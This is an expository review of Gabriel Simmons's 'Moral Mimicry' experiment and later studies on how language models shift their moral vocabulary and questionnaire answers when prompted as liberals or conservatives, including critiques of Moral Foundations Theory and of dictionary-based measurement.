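# Moral Mimicry: How Language Models Fit Moral Arguments to a Political Identity

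## Moral foundations, political groups and the question Simmons asked

Moral mimicry is Gabriel Simmons's term for a behaviour of language models. When the prompt, the text given to the model, names a social group, the model writes moral arguments that carry that group's moral biases. Simmons, then at the University of California, Davis, tested for this with the two main political labels in the United States, "liberal" and "conservative". *Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 used different moral vocabulary for a liberal speaker than for a conservative one, and that the difference broadly matched the one psychologists had reported between American liberals and conservatives.

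The first version, from September 2022, covered GPT-3 alone. In June 2023 Simmons posted a revision that added OpenAI's successor model, GPT-3.5, and Meta's OPT models, which anyone could download. The published version, Simmons (2023), appeared that July in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' Student Research Workshop in Toronto. Simmons thought a model that can put an argument in another group's moral terms might help people understand each other, but might equally give each side more of what it already believes.

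The prompts assigned the political identity to the speaker of the text. A typical prompt described a situation, continued "As a conservative" or "As a liberal", stated that the act was moral or immoral, and ended at the word "because", so that the model had to supply the reasons. Simmons used only persona prompts, which assign the identity to the model or to the speaker of its text. None included a user cue, which is a statement that the person asking is liberal or conservative. The experiment therefore did not test whether models fit their moral arguments to the politics of the person they are talking to. Readers often describe the paper as finding this, and the phrase "tailored to political identity" in its subtitle can be read that way.

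### How a prompt selects a voice

A language model computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is. To generate text, software picks one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the steps:

P(w₁, …, wₙ | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

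The prompt appears in every factor, so replacing "liberal" with "conservative" can change every word that follows, even though the model stays the same.

The probabilities come from training on a very large body of text by many writers. A Baptist sermon and a union newsletter are likely to continue differently, and the opening words usually show which of the two a text is. Training rewards the use of such clues, so the model can continue a text in many voices, and the prompt strongly influences which one it uses. Simmons contrasts this view with earlier studies that asked a model moral questions without giving it an identity, as if it had a single coherent set of biases.

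Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who studied simulated survey respondents, introduced the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how accurately a suitably prompted model reproduces the response patterns of a human group, such as how its members vote or the words partisans use to describe each other. Simmons treats moral mimicry as a case of algorithmic fidelity in which the response is moral vocabulary. Simmons distinguishes this from sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answers toward what the user believes or seems to want, because sycophancy requires a user whose views the model can follow.

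### The five foundations

Simmons needed an account of a group's moral biases to judge whether a model reproduces them, and took it from Moral Foundations Theory. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed the theory in 2004 to explain why similar moral themes recur across cultures. They compared lists of virtues from many societies with evolutionary explanations of social behaviour, and looked for concerns that appeared in both. They argued that people are born ready to feel certain moral intuitions, and that each culture builds its own virtues and rules on these intuitions.

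| Foundation | Everyday example | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Anger at someone who kicks a dog | Individualizing |
| Fairness | Annoyance at a vending machine that keeps the money | Individualizing |
| Loyalty | Contempt for a fan who deserts the home team | Binding |
| Authority | Disapproval of an employee who mocks the boss | Binding |
| Sanctity | Disgust at an act that harms nobody | Binding |

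The individualizing foundations, care and fairness, protect individuals. The binding foundations, loyalty, authority and sanctity, hold groups together by tying people to roles and duties. In *When Morality Opposes Justice*, Haidt and Graham (2007) reasoned that if liberals build their morality on two foundations and conservatives on all five, then justice makes up half of liberal morality and a fifth of conservative morality.

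Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) named this the Moral Foundations Hypothesis in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* and stated it more cautiously. They wrote that liberals rely "primarily" on care and fairness, while conservatives draw "more evenly" on all five foundations. They also warned against equating the two sets of foundations with left and right everywhere, since socialist movements have put the group above the individual and free-market conservatives prize individual liberty.

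### The evidence from people

Graham and colleagues tested the hypothesis in four ways. In one, they asked 1,613 adults how relevant various considerations were to their moral decisions, such as whether someone had been denied their rights. Political identity predicted the ratings for all five foundations in the expected direction, even after controlling for age, gender, education and income. The relation was moderate, with standardized coefficients averaging .25 (0 means no relation).

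Liberals and conservatives differed more on concrete statements. Among 2,212 Americans, the coefficients for agreement were −.32 for care and −.43 for fairness, where a minus sign means stronger agreement among liberals. For loyalty, authority and sanctity they were .67, .62 and .57. A third study asked 8,193 volunteers how much money they would want for breaking a taboo, such as renouncing their citizenship. As predicted, conservatives wanted more than liberals to violate the binding foundations. But once the researchers controlled for religious attendance and other traits, conservatives were also very slightly less willing to violate care and fairness, contrary to the prediction. Graham and colleagues suspected that conservatives are more reluctant to break moral rules of any kind for money.

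The fourth study comes closest to what Simmons later did with models. The researchers counted moral words in 69 sermons from Unitarian churches, which are liberal, and 34 from Southern Baptist churches, which are conservative. Words related to harm and care made up 0.44% of the Unitarian text and 0.26% of the Baptist text, while words related to authority made up 0.46% and 0.98%. Contrary to the hypothesis, loyalty words were more common in the Unitarian sermons (0.52%) than in the Baptist ones (0.22%). Raters who did not know where the passages came from then read 3,281 uses of the most influential words in context. They found that Unitarian ministers often used words like "group" and "individual" to reject loyalty to the group, and the corrected scores matched the hypothesis. The study's support for the loyalty prediction therefore depends on human reading rather than the raw counts.

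These are differences of degree. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, used the same 2,212 Americans, many of whom had also answered as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would. On a scale from 0 to 5, liberals rated the relevance of care at 4.00 and conservatives at 3.43, a gap of 0.57. Participants put the typical liberal at 3.77 and the typical conservative at 2.46, a gap of 1.31. They got the direction of the difference right but exaggerated its size, including for their own side. A model trained on what people write about politics can learn both the real difference and the exaggerated one.

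Later work suggests that the difference in language is smaller. In 2020 the psychologist Jeremy Frimer repeated the sermon analysis twice and extended it to other kinds of text six times. Simmons describes the outcome as a partial replication with smaller effects. Wang and Inbar, who studied the moral language of American politicians, note that Frimer's results were inconsistent and depended on which dictionary he used. They add that word counts become unreliable when the listed words are rare, as moral words usually are. *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric* reports that some studies of politicians' speech find the predicted differences and others find much less, although the link between moral values and ideology in the general public is robust. The evidence that liberals and conservatives endorse different values on questionnaires is therefore stronger than the evidence that they use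 different moral words.

### Objections to the theory

Don Davis and colleagues reported in 2016 that the hypothesis does not replicate well in Black samples. The labels "liberal" and "conservative" may therefore go with different moral profiles in different parts of the American public, which matters for any experiment that uses the labels alone. Simmons acknowledges that their connotations vary across demographic groups and suggests that later work add more details about the speaker to the prompt.

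The number of foundations is also in dispute. Landy and Bartels (2018), in *A Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, point out that the theory began with four and gained loyalty later. Haidt has since proposed liberty as a sixth, while other critics think fewer foundations would be enough. One rival theory, morality as cooperation, which *Morality and Politics* applies to ideology, uses game theory, the mathematics of cooperation and conflict, to derive a different list of moral domains. Graham and colleagues never presented their five foundations as complete. They defended them on the grounds that a model with five related factors fitted their survey data better than models with one, two or three. Zangari, Greco and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models*, cite Swedish research that also favoured five factors, though the fit was less than ideal.

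Critics have accused the standard questionnaire of bias, and its own authors' figures show measurement problems. Researchers use a statistic called Cronbach's alpha to check whether the items on a scale measure the same thing, and usually want it to reach about .70. In the 2009 studies it was .39 for one set of authority items and .24 for one set of loyalty items. The theory's developers have since written a second questionnaire, which they tested in 25 populations in local languages. It splits fairness into equality, the concern that people be treated alike, and proportionality, the concern that people get what they have earned. This addresses an ambiguity in the old scheme, which counts complaints about unequal pay and complaints about unearned benefits as the same concern, fairness, although they often come from opposite political sides. Simmons's study used the older five foundations,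 so it has the same ambiguity.

The harm-based account is a more fundamental challenge because it denies that separate foundations are needed to explain political disagreement. *Assumptions of Vulnerability*, which reports eight studies, argues that everyone judges an act by the harm it seems to cause and that liberals and conservatives differ over who is especially vulnerable to harm. According to PsyPost's *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, both sides rate marginalized groups and the environment as most at risk, but liberals see a wide gap between those groups and the powerful, while conservatives see vulnerability as more evenly spread. Brain imaging gives some support to the idea of separate foundations. In *Moral Foundations Elicit Shared and Dissociable Cortical Activation*, Hopp and colleagues found patterns of activity that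 were partly common to the foundations and partly distinct. The distinct activity is hard to reconcile with a single undifferentiated sense of harm, but it doesn't establish whether the foundations explain political disagreement.

Other researchers accept the foundations but question the political divide. Frimer, Biesanz and colleagues (2013), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Common Moral Foundations When Making Moral Judgments*, had experts score 40 public figures on each foundation, then asked 177 liberal and conservative professors for their moral judgments of those figures. Both groups relied on the same foundations. Voelkel and Brandt (2018), in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, tested whether the familiar survey differences reflect values or hostility between political camps. Their two experiments, with 958 participants, partly supported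 both explanations.

### Why Simmons used the theory anyway

Simmons lists several of these criticisms and gives two reasons for using the theory anyway. It has established methods for scoring the moral content of a text, including dictionaries of words assigned to each foundation. And researchers had already used it to link political affiliation with moral concerns, so the models' output could be compared with a human pattern.

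Neither reason requires the foundations to be innate or to number exactly five. A difference in vocabulary between two sets of generated texts can be measured whatever its psychological origin. The comparison with people is more open to doubt, because it depends on liberals and conservatives talking differently, and Frimer's replication weakened the evidence that they do. If the human difference in word use is small, a model that shows a large one has reproduced a stereotype of the two groups, and its algorithmic fidelity is poor.

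Haidt, whose earlier work on moral intuition led to Moral Foundations Theory, holds that people usually sense right and wrong immediately and make up their reasons afterwards. Simmons's prompts followed a similar order. They stated that an act was moral or immoral and left the model to supply the reasons. The result is a moral rationalization, a text that gives moral reasons for a verdict fixed in advance. The term implies nothing about what the model believes. Because the prompt fixed the verdict, the political label could affect only the argument for it.

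## The original experiment: counting moral words in generated text

### Scenarios, labels and dictated verdicts

Each prompt combined a scenario, a political label and a verdict on what someone had done. In an example from Simmons's slides, the prompt begins "As a conservative, here are the moral arguments for why", followed by the act, stealing from a store, and the verdict that it is immoral. GPT-3 continued with four numbered points: stealing violates property rights, theft is wrong, the owners lose what is rightfully theirs, and stealing is an act of aggression and violence. A single list like this reveals little about the speaker's politics, so Simmons compared averages across thousands of texts.

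The scenarios came from two existing datasets, Moral Stories and ETHICS. Moral Stories contains short narratives in which a character with a goal acts either morally or immorally. Simmons combined the situation, the goal and one of the two actions, and left out the stated moral norm and the consequences, which often explain why the act was right or wrong and would have given the model moral vocabulary. This produced 1,000 scenarios with a moral act and 1,000 with an immoral one. Another 1,000, also split evenly, came from the short scenarios in ETHICS, which are one or two sentences written by paid online workers. ETHICS also has longer scenarios from Reddit, which Simmons left out mainly because of the cost.

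Each of the 3,000 scenarios appeared with each combination of the two labels and two verdicts, which made 12,000 prompts. In half of them, the model had to defend a verdict that most people would reject, such as that a theft was moral.

Liberals and conservatives often disagree about whether an act is wrong. Dictating the verdict to the model keeps this disagreement separate from differences in the reasons, but it also means the experiment cannot show whether a model writing as a conservative would reach different verdicts.

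Simmons tested eleven models. Their size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets.

| Family | Parameters | Training beyond predicting text |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 350 million; 1.3, 6.7, 13 and 30 billion | None |
| GPT-3 | 350 million; 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion | None for the smallest; the others also learned from human-written examples and highly rated model outputs |
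| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion (two versions) | Reinforcement learning from human comparisons for one version; unclear for the other |

The models ran at temperature 0, a setting that always selects the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Output stopped after 64 tokens, or roughly 50 English words. Each prompt therefore produced one short, repeatable answer. Real liberals and conservatives vary a good deal among themselves, but this setting hides any variety the models could have produced.

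### Three word lists

Simmons scored the answers with moral foundations dictionaries. A program counts how many words in a text appear on each foundation's list. In the second version of the dictionary, according to *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), "compassion" and "harm" belong to care, "justice" and "equality" to fairness, "allegiance" and "treason" to loyalty, "obey" and "disobey" to authority, and "sacred" and "sin" to sanctity. Words for upholding a foundation and words for violating it both count towards it, so a passage praising disobedience raises the authority count.

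Simmons used three dictionaries, which *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes and compares. The first, by Graham and Haidt, has nearly 600 entries. In 2019, Frimer and colleagues expanded experts' lists to more than 2,000 words by searching for words with similar patterns of use. In 2021, Hopp and colleagues had annotators highlight moral passages in news articles and built a list of about 3,200 words from those passages. Their extended dictionary gives each word a weight between 0 and 1 for each foundation, so one word can count partly towards several.

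### From counts to a score

Simmons turned the counts into shares. If n_f is the number of words in a text that belong to foundation f, the share of that foundation is

p_f = n_f / (n_care + n_fairness + n_loyalty + n_authority + n_sanctity)

The effect of the label on a foundation is the average difference between the liberal and the conservative text for the same scenario and verdict:

Δ_f = average of (p_f in the liberal text − p_f in the conservative text)

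For the analysis of model size, Simmons combined the five differences into one number, named after the Moral Foundations Hypothesis:

MFH-SCORE = Δ_care + Δ_fairness − Δ_loyalty − Δ_authority − Δ_sanctity

The paper's text calls this an average, but the formula is a sum. It is positive when the labels shift the vocabulary in the direction the hypothesis predicts, and it can run from −2 to 2. An invented pair of texts shows the arithmetic:

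| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the liberal text | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Share | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Words in the conservative text | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Share | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Difference | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

The score is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 − 0 = 1.0.

### Results

Of the 60 differences Simmons reported across the foundations, dictionaries and models, 49 went in the predicted direction. The other 11 were each smaller than one percentage point. The slides call the effects "modest".

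The results were most consistent for care and authority. Simmons tried five wordings of the template, such as asking why the act was "acceptable behavior" or "the right thing to do", and scored the answers with all three dictionaries. In all fifteen combinations of wording and dictionary, care words made up a larger share of the answers under the liberal label, and authority words made up a larger share under the conservative label. Both effects also had the same direction in Moral Stories and ETHICS. Fairness followed the prediction in thirteen combinations; the exceptions were two wordings scored with the second dictionary.

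The results for loyalty and sanctity depended on which dictionary Simmons used. The liberal label lowered the share of sanctity words by one to two points in every wording with the second dictionary, but lowered it in only three of the five wordings with the first. For loyalty, liberal texts had the larger share of words in every wording with the first dictionary, contrary to the hypothesis, but an equal or smaller share in every wording with the extended dictionary. Graham and colleagues had found the same reversal in sermons, where liberal churches scored higher on a raw count of loyalty words until human readers checked the context. Simmons's loyalty result may have the same cause, but nobody read the generated texts for their moral foundations, so it remains unexplained.

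OPT's largest model showed a bigger effect for fairness than for care, and for sanctity than for authority. GPT-3.5 showed the reverse in both comparisons. Simmons suspected that the two model families differed because of their training data or methods.

Simmons measured the correlation between a model's parameter count and its MFH-SCORE using only the Moral Stories texts. The correlation was 0.69 for OPT, 0.23 for GPT-3, and 0.84 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 analysed together.

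### Whether the moral language was any good

A difference between labels would mean little if the models wrote nonsense or scattered moral words at random, so Simmons ran further checks. In one, Simmons rated 100 completions from the largest GPT-3 model by hand for relevance, coherence and agreement with the dictated verdict. Most passed on all three, and the quality was slightly better when the verdict agreed with common morality.

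Simmons also checked whether the models' moral words fitted the situation, using Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday situations with "rules of thumb" such as that it is bad not to follow through on commitments. Annotators had labelled the actions in these rules with moral foundations. Simmons selected 1,300 actions, 130 good and 130 bad for each foundation. For all five foundations, the models used more words from a foundation when the action carried its label.

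The models did less well in a comparison with people. Simmons took 170 situations for which the collection had at least four human-written rules each, scored those rules with the dictionaries and worked out a consensus. The models' word use was generally further from that consensus than individual people's was. Some of the gap may arise because the people wrote one-line rules of thumb while the models wrote arguments.

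### No baseline, and shares that must sum to one

The main comparison is between liberal and conservative texts. It has no condition without a political label, so the difference could come from the liberal label, the conservative label or both. For example, a model might write much the same thing for "As a liberal" as for no label, and change only for conservatives. An irrelevant label such as "As a gardener" would also have been useful, because it would show how much the vocabulary changes when a prompt names any identity.

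The direction of the results partly addresses this worry. If labels changed the wording at random, about 30 of the 60 differences would match the prediction, but 49 did. The 60 differences are not independent trials, though, because the same texts were scored with three dictionaries and the five shares in each text depend on each other.

That dependence arises because the shares sum to one, so when one rises, the combined share of the others must fall. Suppose a conservative text contains one care word and one authority word, and the liberal text contains three care words and one authority word. Authority's share is 50% in the first and 25% in the second, even though both contain the same number of authority words. Under the formula, the conservative label would appear to raise the use of authority language, when the real change could be entirely in care language.

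It follows that the MFH-SCORE holds less information than its five terms suggest. The differences sum to zero, so whatever care and fairness gain together, the binding foundations lose. The score is always twice the combined gain of care and fairness:

MFH-SCORE = 2 × (Δ_care + Δ_fairness)

In the invented pair, 2 × 0.50 gives the same 1.0. A high score is therefore a single finding, not a separate finding about each group of foundations. Counts per hundred words of text would measure each group separately. Graham and colleagues reported their sermon results that way, so the size of their percentages cannot be compared with Simmons's. The experiment can support the claim that the models' difference runs in the same direction as the human one, but the shares cannot show whether it is as large as the human difference or exaggerates it.

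Short texts also make the shares noisy. An answer of about 50 words may contain only a handful of dictionary words, as in the invented pair, where each word accounts for 25 percentage points. Averaging over thousands of scenarios reduces much of this noise, but it doesn't correct errors that always go in the same direction.

### What the dictionaries measure

Simmons concedes that word lists miss nuanced moral expression and recommends adding trained classifiers and human judges. Simmons also defends the word lists by citing two earlier studies, including the sermon study, in which their results corresponded with human labels.

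Later comparisons have been more critical. Nguyen and colleagues found that the first two dictionaries share only 281 words, under half of the first and about a seventh of the second, and that nearly 90% of the extended dictionary appears in neither. A single word can decide a score. One 140-word Reddit post counted as authority because it contained "refuse" once. The second dictionary also lists "father" under authority and "mother" under care, so a story about a mother and father scores on both even if it makes no moral argument.

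Simmons's design protects against some of this. The liberal and conservative texts concern the same scenarios, so a word prompted by the scenario tends to appear in both and cancel out when they are compared. The people who wrote the scenarios leaned left and favoured care and fairness, but Simmons similarly points out that a tilt affecting both labels equally does not create a gap between them. The design does not protect against errors that vary with the label. If "As a conservative" makes a model mention fathers or the law more often, the count for authority can rise whether or not the argument appeals to authority.

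Nguyen and colleagues also compared the dictionaries with their own classifier, Mformer, a language model that they trained further on labelled tweets, Reddit comments and news sentences. They had 87,135 of these texts and held back a tenth for testing. They scored each method by AUC, the chance that it ranks a text that contains a foundation above one that does not, so guessing scores 0.5. On the held-back texts, Mformer scored 0.83 to 0.85, and even a simpler trained model beat the word counts, with 0.76 to 0.81. Mformer again did best, with 0.81 to 0.86, on 320 arguments from online debate sites, which were probably the texts in their tests most like what Simmons's models wrote.

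The word counts often did barely better than chance on the rules of thumb from Social Chemistry 101, which Simmons used for the checks on situation and human consensus. The labels in that collection are noisy, and even Mformer scored only 0.70 to 0.80, so the dictionaries don't account for all of the failure. But such a weak measure makes it hard to tell how far the models depart from human moral language.

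The choice of method can change a study's conclusion. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated an earlier analysis of Reddit posts about family and marriage, the second dictionary made every foundation except fairness look prominent, whereas with Mformer only loyalty stood out. *MoralBERT* (Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in accuracy with a different word list that extends the first dictionary. On a scale where 1 is perfect detection, the list averaged 0.26 and the paper's trained classifier averaged 0.48.

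The alternatives to the dictionaries also have problems. Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, describe word lists as having very low accuracy, but every general-purpose language model they tested as a rater missed more than half of the posts that annotators had labelled with loyalty or sanctity, the two foundations where Simmons's results most need checking. Trained classifiers have trouble with unfamiliar material. Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, report that Mformer's AUC falls from 0.89 on tweets to 0.70 on the Social Chemistry rules, where their own newer classifier gets 0.77. Rescoring Simmons's texts with a trained classifier would improve on counting words, provided that people first checked its labels on a sample of model-written arguments.

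It is also unclear how closely a writer's moral vocabulary reflects their moral concerns. *MFTCXplain* (2025) cites a 2021 study that compared people's use of dictionary words with their answers to the standard questionnaire and found a link that varied by foundation. Zangari and colleagues likewise warn that some moral concerns show in language more than others. This hardly affects Simmons's narrower claim that the label changes the vocabulary, but it matters a great deal for the inference from vocabulary to "moral biases".

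### Size and training

The correlations with size are based on only five models for OPT, four for GPT-3, and six for the two OpenAI families together. If each model supplies one data point, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 with five points, or 0.95 with four, to be significant at the usual 5% level. The correlations of 0.69 and 0.23 are too low to be significant.

The correlation of 0.84 is statistically significant, since six points require about 0.81, but size cannot explain the jump from 0.23. The two GPT-3.5 models that Simmons added raised the correlation because they scored higher than the largest GPT-3 model, which has the same 175 billion parameters. They differed from it in their training, which included computer code as well as text and, as Simmons notes, additional fine-tuning. Simmons concludes that parameter count is not the only factor. Even within GPT-3, size and fine-tuning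 are hard to separate, because the smallest model was the only one without fine-tuning. The OPT models allow a cleaner comparison because none of them were fine-tuned, and their effects did tend to grow with size.

Simmons also acknowledges choosing the template wordings by hand. A more systematic choice might have produced a more varied set. The study left out BLOOM, another large open model, because of budget limits, and Meta's LLaMA models because they came out after the experiments ended.

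## Tests that give the political identity to the model

Simmons tested models of the GPT-3 generation and measured moral content by counting moral words. Later researchers gave political identities to newer models and measured moral content in other ways, mostly with questionnaires. People have answered the same questionnaires, so several of these studies could also check the models against real liberals and conservatives.

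### Written reasoning from newer models

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a replication, because its models wrote out their moral reasoning. The study tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on 131 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. Human annotators had split evenly on every dispute. For each one, a model wrote about 250 words and then rated who deserved more blame, from 1 (the narrator) to 5 (the other people).

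Each of the 500 personas combined an age, a gender, a country, a social class, a personality profile and one of four political positions: libertarian left, libertarian right, authoritarian left or authoritarian right. Liu and colleagues used rating scales to score the models' positions on six moral foundations, so their result does not depend on word lists. The six were the usual five plus liberty.

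Political position had a statistically significant effect on the foundation scores in all four models. Conservative personas put more weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity, and liberal personas on care and fairness. The paper presents these scores in charts with significance tests, without numerical effect sizes, so it supports the direction of Simmons's finding but gives little evidence of its size. In a second experiment, personas that disagreed debated each other, and their rhetoric was scored. In the opening turns, the two left-wing groups scored 3.13 and 3.22 for emotional appeals, and the two right-wing groups scored 2.81 and 2.84. Scores for appeals to credibility hardly differed, ranging from 2.52 to 2.64.

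Liu and colleagues also let the models reach their own verdicts, whereas Simmons had told them which verdict to give. Libertarian-left personas blamed the narrator least, and authoritarian-right personas blamed the narrator most. A political identity can therefore change a model's verdict as well as its reasons, at least in cases that divide people evenly.

The study also tested the models without a persona, a baseline that Simmons's study lacked. GPT-4o's baseline average was 2.86 on the blame scale, and every group of personas lowered the score, towards blaming the narrator. Llama's and Qwen's scores moved the other way. Some of what looks like the effect of a particular identity may therefore come from assigning any identity at all.

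The prompts made a political effect easy to obtain because they told the model that its reasoning should reflect every aspect of its identity, including its political ideology. The label "authoritarian" also nearly names the authority foundation, so high authority scores may partly reflect the prompt's wording. None of the political labels was "liberal" or "conservative", but two of the personality descriptions used those words, giving the very open persona liberal views and the closed one conservative views. The researchers sampled personas at random, so this should not favour any political group, but it does mix politics into their findings on personality.

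### Early questionnaire results

In 2023, two groups gave GPT-3 models the standard moral foundations questionnaire, and their results seem to conflict with Simmons's. Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, tested several versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, adding sentences such as "You are politically liberal" to the prompt. They measured the distance between a model and a human group by summing the absolute differences between their scores on the five foundations, each scored from 0 to 5.

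The GPT-3 version called DaVinci2 adapted best to the prompts. The liberal prompt cut its distance from liberals in an online sample from 4.03 to 2.53, but the conservative prompt raised its distance from conservatives in the same sample from 1.23 to 2.44. Under the conservative prompt, the model gave fairness too little weight, although real conservatives value it strongly. Abdulhai and colleagues suggested that the model had absorbed "a sort of caricature" of conservatism. PaLM and the other GPT-3 versions did not adapt to the prompts in the same way.

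Abdulhai and colleagues also had DaVinci2 talk to a fundraiser for the charity Save the Children, 20 times for each prompt. It gave $95.86 on average as a liberal, $92.66 with no identity and $23.93 as a conservative. The conservative average was low because that persona usually refused to give anything. Research they cite found that American conservatives give more than American liberals. The binding foundations don't seem to explain the model's low donations. A prompt chosen to raise its loyalty score brought the average donation to $144.87, and one chosen to raise its authority score brought it to $97.71. The word "conservative" must have lowered donations in some other way, perhaps through a stereotype of conservatives as ungenerous.

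Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, reported that GPT-3.5 had right-leaning moral foundations even when it called itself a liberal. In about 1,030 separate runs, they asked the model to state its political orientation, without assigning it an identity, and then to rate how relevant various concerns were to moral judgment. It called itself strongly conservative in 99.6% of the runs. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, it called itself strongly liberal in 99.3%, which means it had almost always picked the last option on the list.

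The table compares the two sets of runs to people's ratings of the same concerns. Each figure is the average liberal score minus the average conservative score.

| Foundation | GPT-3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.18 | +0.45 |
| Fairness | +0.07 | +0.60 |
| Loyalty | −0.14 | −0.97 |
| Authority | +0.02 | −0.93 |
| Sanctity | −0.19 | −1.44 |

Four of the five differences are in the direction the Moral Foundations Hypothesis predicts, though all are much smaller than in people. GPT-3.5 looked right-leaning because it rated authority and sanctity far higher than human liberals do (3.36 against 1.88 for authority), but it also rated care and fairness slightly higher. On one measure of distance, the runs given a liberal identity were closest to human conservatives, and on two others they were closest to moderates. The model seems to have endorsed most moral concerns put to it, rather than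 conservative ones in particular.

### More models and more personas

In *Political Bias in LLMs*, Münker (2025) repeated the comparison with people using twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model filled in the questionnaire 50 times in each of four conditions: as a liberal, as a moderate, as a conservative and with no persona (2,400 questionnaires in total). Münker compared the results with two mainly American samples and one South Korean sample. The average distance was 0.665 between liberal personas and human liberals, and 0.972 between conservative personas and human conservatives, where 0 is a perfect match.

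In most of the models, the moderate persona resembled the conservatives in the online sample more closely than the conservative persona did. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the moderate persona's distance from those conservatives was 0.574 and the conservative persona's was 1.361. The conservative label moved the models past real conservatives or in another direction, the same failure that Abdulhai and colleagues had seen in DaVinci2. Larger models did no better than small ones, whereas Simmons found an upward trend with size in OPT. The prompt may have distorted the scores, because it offered labels from 0 to 5 but limited answers to 1 to 5, which excluded the strongest disagreement.

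Using only a label may be part of the problem, since "conservative" means different things to different groups of Americans. To separate the possibilities, *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of answers with human data: the models' default answers, answers under an explicitly named ideology, and answers from personas built from demographic details.

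Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, asked how far any persona moves a model. They gave 100 general personas, not chosen for their politics, to 15 models from six developers and put each of the 30 questions to each persona ten times. From the answers they calculated two numbers:

Robustness = 1 / (average standard deviation of one persona's repeated answers to one question)

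Susceptibility = average, over questions, of the standard deviation between the personas' mean answers

Robustness varied about 33-fold across models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 108, meaning its repeated answers typically differed by less than a hundredth of a point. The least robust models scored about 3.3, a typical difference of roughly 0.3 points. Susceptibility varied much less, from 0.66 to 1.04 points on the scale from 0 to 5, and was almost uncorrelated with robustness. A model that repeats the same answer under one persona can therefore answer very differently under another, so consistency under a single persona is not evidence of a fixed moral outlook.

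Costa and colleagues attribute robustness to post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, because models from the same developer had similar scores. They attribute susceptibility to the earlier training on text because they found no significant difference between developers. The second inference is weaker because 15 models are too few to rule out such a difference, and they did not compare any model before and after post-training.

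### Why questionnaires and arguments can disagree

A questionnaire measures each foundation separately, so a model can rate all five highly, as GPT-3.5 did. A 50-word argument can include only a few considerations, and Simmons's scores were shares, so one foundation's score could rise only if others fell. A model could therefore agree with every questionnaire item under both political labels and still open with harm when writing as a liberal and with duty when writing as a conservative.

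Questionnaire items also name the moral value for the model, which only has to pick a number in response to a statement like "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn". A model arguing about a theft would have to bring up authority unprompted, and the situation limits which values fit. Simmons's prompts limited them further by dictating the verdict that the model had to argue for.

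Other factors, such as the order of the options, can also influence multiple-choice answers. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's training data may have included completed questionnaires, mostly from conservatives. Park and colleagues cautioned that the right-leaning pattern might be specific to their survey prompt.

For these reasons, a weak or reversed result on a questionnaire does not refute Simmons's finding about arguments. The written reasoning that Liu and colleagues collected is more direct evidence about that finding. Questionnaires are better for judging accuracy, because the model's scores can be compared with human scores on the same scale.

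### Accuracy and stereotype

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, measured how much models exaggerate the differences between the American parties. They did not give the models an identity. They asked six models how Democrats and Republicans would answer survey questions, 20 times each, and compared the predictions with the answers of actual party members. If R and D are the real Republican and Democratic averages, then

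predicted Republican average = R + γ × (R − D)

A γ of 0 means the prediction is accurate, and a positive γ means it places Republicans too far from Democrats. If the real averages were 4 for Republicans and 3 for Democrats, a γ of 0.6 would give a prediction of 4.6 for Republicans.

| | γ, moral questionnaire | γ, policy survey |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.27 | 1.66 |
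| GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Gemini | 0.45 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.33 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| People | not measured | 0.44 |

The human data for the moral questionnaire came from 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats. Four models clearly exaggerated the Republican position, Llama 2 was almost exactly right on average, and Llama 3 placed Republicans too close to Democrats. The exaggeration was greatest for loyalty and authority and slight for care and sanctity. Results varied a lot around these averages. For example, GPT-4's average of 0.60 has a standard deviation of 1.13.

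Jeoung and colleagues had no human predictions for the moral questionnaire, so they could not say whether models exaggerate moral differences more than people do. The study of moral stereotypes by Graham, Nosek and Haidt allows a rough comparison. Its participants' guesses about how much the typical conservative values care correspond to a γ of about 1.7, higher than any model's average in the table. These guesses cover only one foundation and come from a different sample, but they give no reason to think that models exaggerate more than people.

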